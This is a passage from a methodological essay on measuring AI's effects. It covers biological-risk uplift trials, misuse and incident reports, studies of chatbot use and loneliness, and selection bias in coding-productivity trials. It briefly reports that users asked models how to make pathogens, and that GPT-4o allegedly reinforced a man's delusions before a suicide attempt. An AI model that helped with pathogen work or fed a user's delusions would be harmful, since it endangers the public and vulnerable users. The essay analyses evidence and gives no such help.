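AI looked more useful for partial progress. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance came after the random assignment, so this comparison is partly observational. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but the steps are not independent, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results. They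 estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Test scores measure the model without the person

Developers test models far more often than they run trials, because a test takes days and needs no participants. Low scores used to be informative, because a model with less knowledge than experts was unlikely to raise a novice to their level. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but have since passed them on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As one of the Active Site trial's researchers writes for METR (2026), test scores alone are therefore no longer enough to rule out a danger.

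High scores do not establish a danger either, because the person has to get the model's knowledge out of it and then use it. Zhang and colleagues gave some of the same tests to models alone and to novices with AI:

| Test | Models alone | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.492 | 0.253 |
| LAB-Bench, on laboratory research | 0.605 | 0.422 |
| Human pathogens | 0.411 on average | 0.413 |
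| Humanity's Last Exam, on hard academic questions | 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best model | 0.278 |

In molecular biology, novices with AI scored only about half as high as the models did alone. On the last test, the novices scored higher than any model alone, though a few participants had found the test's questions posted in full online. We therefore can't tell from a model's score even whether a novice using it will do better or worse than the model.

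Uplift also depends on how well novices would do without AI, which no test of a model measures. On a virology test, novices averaged 0.051 with only the internet and 0.277 with AI. If they had averaged 0.2 with only the internet, the same score with AI would have been a much smaller gain.

The two main trials used many of the same models, yet one found a large gain on computer-based tasks and the other found no clear gain in finished laboratory work. The trials had different participants, so the comparison is not exact. One explanation from Hong and colleagues is that experts write test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In both arms, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

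Developers are trying to make tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests often use images that scientists selected for publication. The new tasks may better measure what AI agents can interpret, but they still don't test novices working with AI.

### Heavy and light users in the same trial

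In an observational analysis of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues also checked whether participants with access to AI did better at growing cells if they used it more. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and they took this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success.

The interval is too wide to rule out a link. Selection bias could also hide one, since participants chose how much to use AI and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions. The lower-rated agents at Alibaba may have done the same.

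This result cannot serve as the observational half of a within-study comparison, because it compares more AI use with less, while the trial compares access with no access. To make a proper comparison using the same harmless tasks, researchers could add an arm in which people choose whether to use AI, as Shadish and colleagues did with their lessons, and adjust for prior skill and motivation. That would show how well adjustment works for volunteers on stand-in tasks, but not for real attackers.

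### Forecasts made before the results

When nobody has run a trial, people often rely on expert judgment. Parry, Williams and colleagues tested that judgment in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by asking 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The last two columns come from those medians, and the interval for the trial's difference is calculated from the trial's counts by a standard method.

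| | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−10 to 7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Forecasters expected too many novices to succeed, especially with AI. Whether they were wrong about uplift depends on how one measures it. All the predicted differences in percentage points lie outside the trial's interval for the difference, but all the predicted ratios lie inside its interval for the ratio. The trial is strong evidence against the claim that AI would enable another 15 novices in every 100 to finish, but only weak evidence against the claim that AI doubles a novice's chances, because doubling a success rate of 6.6 percent adds only 6.6 percentage points.

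The trial's planners made a similar mistake. When they chose the number of participants, they assumed that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it.

Superforecasters came closest on the success rates. Virologists were furthest off despite knowing the work best, but they predicted the smallest ratio. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the differences between them, and one trial is only one test of forecasting skill.

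Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how results on the laboratory task relate to real harm. The median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, at 0.3 percent. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell to 0.2 percent, though 30 of them did not change their forecast. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median would rise to 0.7 percent. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to more than double the risk of an outbreak, which no uplift trial can check.

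### What threat reports can add

AI companies watch for dangerous requests and sometimes publish what they find. Anthropic monitors its models for signs of misuse, including in biology. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Such evidence comes from the actual population of users, which no trial can recruit. It can show that some people make these requests and what kind of help they want.

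A company's misuse log cannot show what difference the model made. If a company closes 200 accounts for dangerous biology questions in one year and 400 in the next, more people may have had bad intentions, the product may have gained users, or the company's detection may have improved. The log usually ends with the conversation, so it does not show whether the person went on to attempt anything, or what they would have found with a search engine. If the model refused to answer, the log still includes the request, even though AI may have given no help. The log also misses people who avoided detection or ran a model on their own computer. Incident databases have some of the same gaps.

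Matching or weighting cannot fix this, because a threat report typically records no outcomes, either for users or for similar people without AI. Threat reports are more useful for making trials realistic. If detected users mostly ask for help with one stage of the work, or have more training than an undergraduate, researchers can change the trial's stand-in task or participants to match.

Hacking is easier to study because contests provide legal targets and clear measures of success. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novices who used AI agents in such contests and concluded that the agents made it easier to get started. Novices also improve with practice, so estimating uplift from their progress would require a comparable group without AI. There is still much less public evidence from randomized trials in cybersecurity than in biology.

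### Two readings of the laboratory result

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reaches a reassuring conclusion, with "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial's conditions support this, because they were easier than those a lone novice would face outside it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and models without safety filters, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Even so, about 95 percent of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks.

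On the other reading, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Because so few people succeeded, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

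The models are also out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that lack of manual skill had stopped the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

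Wrong advice from the models had contributed to these failures, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That figure is probably too high, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the lab. Only a new trial can measure the effect of better advice.

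In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that lack of laboratory experience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills. The low success rates in the Active Site trial are some evidence against this, although more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells.

The two readings are compatible if each is limited to what the trial tested. Using mid-2025 models for eight weeks is unlikely to cause a large rise in the share of novices who complete the core tasks. The trial provides little evidence about a doubling from a very low base, experts, or the models available at the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

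STREAM's advice on uplift studies would help readers see such limits. Its 28 formal criteria apply to tests of models, and McCaslin and colleagues describe their guidance on human trials as preliminary. They recommend that researchers report the size of effect the study could detect, how they recruited participants, what AI training participants received, and which models and safeguards they used. They also recommend that researchers explain why they chose the task and how they kept the control group from using AI. For test scores, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which results would count as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this in advance.

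Researchers need several trials with different models to find out whether test scores predict uplift. One large laboratory trial provides only one data point, and better reporting would not change that. METR's researcher proposes running large trials about every six months to check the tests that developers use in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. If each new trial recorded the models' test scores as well as the novices' results, researchers could see whether uplift rises with scores.

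## What can usage records and incident reports show about harm to users?

Incident reports can show that a kind of harm happens, and usage records can show how many people use a system in ways that might lead to it. Neither alone can show how much harm the system caused.

The AI Incident Database collects news coverage of harms and failures involving AI, and combines reports about the same event into one numbered entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors, lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, 37 percent more than the 108 Atherton had counted in the three months to the end of January. This increase is very weak evidence about whether AI became more harmful.

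At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then worked backwards through the local news to find earlier cases. That search alone produced a number of entries equal to more than a third of the total increase of 40. Many of the other events were already old when the database added them. For example, at least eight of the 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks describe events from 2024 or 2025. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

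Publicity also affects the count. Atherton told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that journalists cover only some incidents. The OECD, which runs its own incident monitor, notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the denominator, and an estimate of risk should use the number of people who used the system and for how long, rather than the number of news stories.

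Measuring harm also requires a comparison group. Suppose 400 million people use a chatbot, and each year 10 in every 100,000 people have a certain kind of mental health crisis for reasons unrelated to AI. About 40,000 users would have a crisis each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it in the weeks before, and some of the transcripts would look alarming. A database built from a few dozen news stories would look much the same whether the chatbot caused another 4,000 crises or prevented 4,000.

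### What a single report can establish

A single report can be strong evidence that AI caused a harm when it is obvious what would have happened without AI. One entry describes a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. The car's driving clearly put it there, so no control group is needed. Similarly, a lawyer who had not used a chatbot would be unlikely to cite a court case that does not exist. But such a report shows only that the system caused one particular harm. Determining whether robotaxis make roads more dangerous overall would require crash rates per mile for robotaxis and for human drivers on similar roads.

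The entries on chatbots and mental health are harder to interpret. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. The conversation may have made him worse, or his delusions may already have been growing when it began. A transcript can help investigators judge which is more likely, but it cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

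Such cases are still useful for deciding what to study. A trial usually measures only the outcomes its researchers thought of beforehand, and a report of an unexpected harm gives them a reason to add a question about it. The AI Incident Database describes itself as a repository of AI failures, similar to the databases kept for aviation and road accidents. Like companies' threat reports on misuse, it is useful mainly for showing what can go wrong.

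### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Usage records do have a denominator, since a company knows how many people use its product. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined such records with a survey and a randomized trial, which is the closest thing to a within-study comparison of harm from a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. They also received 4,076 survey responses.

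Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, while a few showed it in over half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues saw some people's conversations become more emotional over time, but could not tell from the records whether ChatGPT's behavior or something in the users' lives had caused the change.

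Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe the trial in full. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They did not assign how much people used it beyond the minimum, so the trial's findings rest on different kinds of evidence:

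| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People used the voice modes for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text) | Random assignment |
| People were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also socialized less | A before-and-after comparison |
| People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more | A comparison of people who chose different amounts of use |
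| For the same amount of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users | Random assignment, then adjustment for something the assignment had changed |
| For the same amount of use, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones | The same |

The finding about heavy use is the most worrying and among the least secure. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the link arose because people's lives affected their use of the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting point, which deals with this part of the problem. But a breakup in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat, and the researchers could not detect that from any first-day measurement.

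The comparisons of voice and text that adjust for amount of use are less reliable than they look. Suppose lonely people chat for five minutes a day by text and everyone else for three, and voice adds two minutes for everybody without changing how lonely anyone feels. Among people who chat for five minutes a day, the text users are then lonely and the voice users are not, so comparing people with the same amount of use would make voice seem to relieve loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start should remove much of this bias, but not the part that comes from changes during the study. The randomized comparison would include everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text, however long they used it.

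The researchers also did not control who completed the study. They recruited 2,539 people, and only 981 finished. Each of the nine combinations of mode and conversation type ended with at least 99 people, so no condition lost far more than the rest, but the people who stayed could still have differed between conditions.

Phang and colleagues compared voice and text conversations in both usage records and the trial. In nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose their mode, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

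That is probably right, but the trial differed from ordinary use. Nearly 70 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and two-thirds were assigned a topic each day. Voice might have a larger effect on people who choose it and talk about whatever they like. Phang and colleagues also expected that assigning tasks and voices would reduce emotional use.

### The missing group without a chatbot

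Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, and they note that the small fall in loneliness could have come from holidays or the season. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a university trial, included students without an AI wellbeing tool, and they also became less lonely over the semester. Loneliness fell only slightly faster among students who had the tool.

Studies that recruit lonely people also have to account for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. Phang and colleagues point to it in the ChatGPT trial, where people who socialized little at the start tended to socialize more by the end, and very sociable people tended to socialize less. Regression to the mean may also partly explain why LaLonde's untrained controls earned more later.

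A trial summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. It found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but with so few people, it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People also reported seeing others in person more often. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

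This effect is small, and dropout could have produced some of it. About 86 percent of the people assigned to the long break completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. By a rough calculation, dropout could explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left the one-day group were about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That would be a large difference, but a smaller one could explain part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout.

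The trial also excluded anyone too attached to AI to give it up for $40 a week, and these users are among the people who matter most in the debate about harm. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the conversation topics.

### Does heavy use cause the harm?

Research on social media shows that comparing heavy users with light ones can overstate harm. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Deactivation improved their wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations, much less than the correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing would have suggested. Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* similarly contrasts the small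 causal effects of social media with the headlines based on surveys.

Unhappy people probably use Facebook more, which would explain at least some of the gap. The two estimates also measure different effects. The correlation reflects years of use, and four weeks away from Facebook may not undo years of harm. The trial also covered only people who were willing to deactivate.

Zhao and colleagues' trial allows a rough version of the same check for chatbots. Daily ChatGPT use before the trial had almost no relationship with how much a person's loneliness fell. If time spent with ChatGPT made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. This makes it more likely that the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial came from selection. The check is not conclusive, because participants reported their own daily use, probably with a lot of error,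 and Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest AI may become more embedded in people's routines over time. But nobody randomized when people opened their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in how easily they can find other company for two weeks.

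The longer-term evidence on people who use chatbots as companions is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 users, or 37 percent, answered again about a year later. The study corrected for dropout statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about why people didn't return. Even with no dropout, losing touch with friends might lead someone both to turn to a companion and to feel worse.

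### Choosing how to use a coding assistant

A trial of a different harm, losing a chance to learn, also combines random assignment with personal choice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Participants who had the assistant scored about 50 percent, and those without it scored about 65 percent. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, and the published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. This estimate rests on random assignment. In two earlier pilots on another recruitment platform, 25 to 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings in the main study to protect the random assignment.

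They then watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six styles of use:

| Style | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
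| Relied on AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows, who asked the AI to explain things, averaged 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. This doesn't show that using AI this way does no harm, because those 12 chose how to use it, and the group without AI also included people who would have asked for explanations if given the assistant.

These scores fit two very different interpretations. Suppose everyone would have scored 65 percent without AI. Then the better styles raised scores by 4 points, and the worse ones, which averaged 33 percent, lowered them by 32. Alternatively, suppose the people who asked for explanations were stronger or more curious programmers who would have scored 80 percent without AI, while the rest would have scored 50. The average without AI is still 65, but AI lowered scores by 11 points in the first group and 17 in the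 second. We can't tell from the trial's randomized comparison which interpretation is right.

Anthropic says in its summary of the trial that this part of the analysis does not establish a causal link between style and learning. A new trial could test for one by randomly assigning people to ask only for explanations or only for code. Without a new trial, an analyst could check whether the people in the top three rows had also scored higher on the short test of related knowledge that everyone took beforehand.

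*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. The help may have caused them to learn less, or they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard. Comparing everyone who was offered cheap help with everyone who was offered expensive help, whether or not they asked for it, would be more informative.

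Records of practice cover many more people but have the same weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that appeared to rely more on AI was associated with slower improvement, except among users who appeared on the rosters of elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that these competitions, which ban AI, select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. So AI may look harmless in this group because of who gets into it.

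Most usage logs do not record learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that logs capture people's use of existing skills much more readily than their learning of new ones. A log from the coding trial would have shown everyone in the AI group finishing both tasks, but it would have missed the problem that the quiz revealed.

### Are side effects easier to estimate than benefits?

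In medicine, observational studies have estimated unintended harms surprisingly well. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, collected 58 comparisons between pooled trials and pooled observational studies of the same side effect. For each comparison, they divided the odds ratio from the trials by the odds ratio from the observational studies, so 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 1.03, with a 95 percent interval of 0.93 to 1.15.

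The usual explanation is that the risk of a side effect rarely affects who gets a treatment. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with high blood pressure, so users and non-users already differ in what the drug is meant to change. But when a healthy young woman chooses a contraceptive, her risk of a blood clot may not affect her choice. If so, the contraceptives themselves are more likely to be the cause of any difference in clots between women on different ones.

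The average masks differences within individual comparisons. In 21 of the 58, the trials and observational studies led to different conclusions about whether there was a significant effect. In one, on hormone therapy and breast cancer, they found effects in opposite directions, apparently because women in the trials started treatment at a different time relative to menopause than women in the observational studies.

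In *An empirical comparison of the harmful effects for randomized controlled trials*, Dai, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2023) matched 119 trials with observational studies of the same side effect and a similar size. Dividing the observational odds ratio by the trial's gave an average of 0.96 (0.87 to 1.07). But the individual ratios had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a logarithmic scale, so the two studies in a pair commonly differed by a factor of three or more. Half of the pairs had no more than 100 participants per study, and most of the spread was probably chance. Dai and colleagues suggest that when events are rare, chance may outweigh any selection bias. In that case, the close average agreement would be less reassuring for a study of millions of chatbot users, where chance is small and the bias remains.

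The argument about side effects also fails for people who turn to a chatbot in distress. Their distress is both the reason they use it and a cause of the outcome researchers are worried about. Suppose 10 percent of people are in distress, and their yearly risk of a crisis is 10 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. Suppose also that 60 percent of people in distress use a chatbot, compared with 30 percent of the others, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

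| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Share in distress | 18% | 6% |
| Crises per 10,000 people | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Users appear to have a 72 percent higher risk than non-users. Comparing users with non-users separately among people in distress and among everyone else would remove the difference, but chat logs don't allow this comparison. They contain no non-users, and they usually begin only when someone starts using the product, so they don't show how that person was doing the month before.

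The argument works better for harms that have little to do with why people use AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT to make spreadsheets for work probably didn't start because they were lonely. An observational study of loneliness might be less biased among these users than among people who use AI companions, though a demanding job may lead someone to use ChatGPT more and also leave them less time for friends.

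### How many people would a trial need?

For the rarest and most serious harms, a trial would have to be enormous. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, is approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot and p₂ the risk with it. If the chatbot doubles a risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 people per group. A trial of that size would have, on average, only about 24 cases in the group without the chatbot and 47 in the group with it. Detecting a 10 percent increase, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, would require about 16 million people per group.

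If those risks are annual, a four-week trial would have only a thirteenth as many cases, and detecting the doubling would take about 3 million people per group. For a year-long trial, paying 470,000 people the $100 that participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial received would cost $47 million, and a year of participation would surely cost more than a month.

Existing trials are far too small to be reassuring about such harms. If the risk is 2 in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have an average of 0.2 cases. Even if a trial of that size had no cases, the true risk could still be as high as about 30 in 10,000, by the usual 95 percent limit. Trials can measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness or dependence, but researchers must then assume how much a change in loneliness affects the risk of a crisis.

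A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a large enough trial, as Facebook did with advertising, but consent is the obstacle. Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Randomizing the order in which users receive a new protective feature might be easier to justify, but the company would still need a way to learn about crises that happen away from the product.

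Researchers who study rare diseases often use case-control studies instead. They find people who have had the outcome and similar people who have not, and compare what each group was exposed to beforehand. If 30 percent of people use a chatbot and using one doubles the risk, a study with about 140 cases and 140 controls would have the same 80 percent power as the trial with 470,000 people. Hospitals serving about a million people would see about 140 cases in a year.

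This solves the problem of size but not of selection. In the distress example, a case-control study would find that cases were much more likely to have used a chatbot, even though the chatbot harmed nobody. Target trial emulation would help with timing by starting the comparison when people first use the chatbot, but the researchers would also need to know who was already in distress at that point. Medical records from before the first conversation could show this for some people, but many others never saw a doctor about their distress.

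## When is the trial itself a poor benchmark?

A trial is a poor benchmark when the comparison between its groups is biased, or when that comparison is fair but covers different people, tasks or tools from the observational estimate. AI trials have had both problems, and the spread of AI makes them harder to avoid. Once most people use a tool, few will agree to work without it, and those who do may be the ones who gain least from it.

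### METR's second trial of coding tools

METR ran into this when it tried to update its early-2025 trial, in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt. From August 2025, METR recruited 57 open-source developers, 10 of them from the first trial. As in that trial, the developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

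METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18 percent for returning developers (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent) and by −4 percent for new developers (−15 to +9 percent). TFD analyzed all the developers together and found a time saving of 6 percent.

METR considers these figures an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

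Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI. Developers submit 60 percent of their tasks to the trial, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on those. They withhold the other 40 percent, on which AI saves 50 percent. The trial finds a saving of 10 percent, but the average saving across all tasks is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 percent.

The share of work withheld in METR's trial may have been smaller, because 30 to 50 percent is the share of developers who withheld any work, not the share of work withheld. If 40 percent of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10 percent of the work would be missing, and the true average in the example would be 14 percent. This calculation still leaves out the developers who refused to join, and METR thinks its trial is probably missing the most active AI users.

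TFD roughly adjusted for both kinds of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those in the data with the largest savings. This raised the estimate from 6 to 20 percent. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure and does not present it as a best guess. But even these assumptions could understate the savings on some of the missing work. The largest saving TFD estimated for any developer was 25 percent, while finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90 percent.

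METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That would follow if developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most, but they could only go by where they expected it to help, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. However, TFD found larger savings on tasks where developers had forecast them, so METR is probably right about the direction of the error, though its size is unknown.

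### A biased trial or a different question

Developers withheld some tasks before METR's lottery, but the lottery still divided the submitted tasks at random. The comparison was therefore fair, and the trial could give a sound answer about those tasks. It would be a mistake to apply that answer to all of the developers' work.

Dropping tasks after random assignment makes the comparison unfair. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 6, and AI halves both times. The averages are 4 hours without AI and 2 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks assigned to be done without AI, the tasks they finish without it average only 3.3 hours. AI then appears to save 40 percent of the time instead of 50, so the estimate is wrong even for the tasks the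 developers submitted.

According to TFD, METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take. This adjustment helps if developers abandoned tasks they expected to be long, but not if they abandoned tasks that turned out harder than expected.

### Controls who use AI anyway

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, because a control group probably can't get an experimental drug but can easily open a chatbot. Researchers call this contamination, and it usually shrinks the difference between the groups.

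Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tried to measure how many people in their control group used AI anyway. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email about a business problem, and gave a random half an AI assistant. Everyone could earn a gift card worth up to about 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, so the controls had a good reason to cheat. The researchers recorded when participants left the page. They also saved each answer every minute and looked for chatbot formatting and sudden jumps in length. They concluded that 13 percent of the controls had probably used AI. Both checks would have missed anyone who copied answers from a phone without leaving the page.

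Among the less educated participants, access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations. In that group, 81 percent of those with access used the assistant, and an estimated 11 percent of the controls cheated by using AI. If AI helped those controls just as much, the effect of using it was 1.24 ÷ (0.81 − 0.11), or about 1.8 standard deviations. If no controls had cheated, the effect of access would have been 0.81 × 1.8, or about 1.4 standard deviations.

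The figure of 1.24 is still correct for an employer who wants to know how much an official assistant adds when staff can already find one elsewhere, but it is too low as an estimate of the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Researchers can prevent most contamination if they control the setting. In the Active Site biology trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI for the control group on both the laptops they provided and the network. They also blocked email and messaging apps. Only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. An office could hardly impose such rules for eight weeks, and controls who followed them would not be working normally.

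Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty after the study, so participants can admit to cheating without penalty. McCaslin and colleagues accept that researchers usually can't anticipate every form of contamination, and advise them to report what they did to limit it.

### Effects that spread to colleagues

AI can also affect people in a trial's control group who never use it. If a developer with an AI agent teaches a colleague in the control group a useful trick, the control group does better and the trial underestimates the benefit of AI. If the developer's extra code gives that colleague more work, the trial overestimates the benefit.

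Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found signs of extra work. AI agents raised coding productivity, but code reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. As a result, these gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output.

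Suppose everyone on a team closes 10 tasks a week, and a trial gives AI agents to half of them. The agents add 3 tasks for each user, but reviewing the extra code takes up time that each team member would have used to close 1 task. Users now close 12 tasks and the controls 9, so the measured gain is 3. If the firm then gives agents to everyone, the reviewing doubles and displaces 2 tasks per person, so everyone closes 11, a gain of only 1 over the original 10.

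Assigning whole teams to one group or the other keeps most of these effects within a group, but it makes the estimate less precise because members of a team tend to have similar output. The variance of the estimate is multiplied by approximately:

1 + (team size − 1) × (share of the variation in output that lies between teams)

Assigning people to AI by team makes a trial's estimate less precise than assigning them individually, because teammates tend to have similar outcomes. If teams have 10 people and differences between teams account for a 0.2 share of the variance in outcomes, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. A trial that assigns 1,000 people by team therefore provides about as much information as one that assigns 360 individually.

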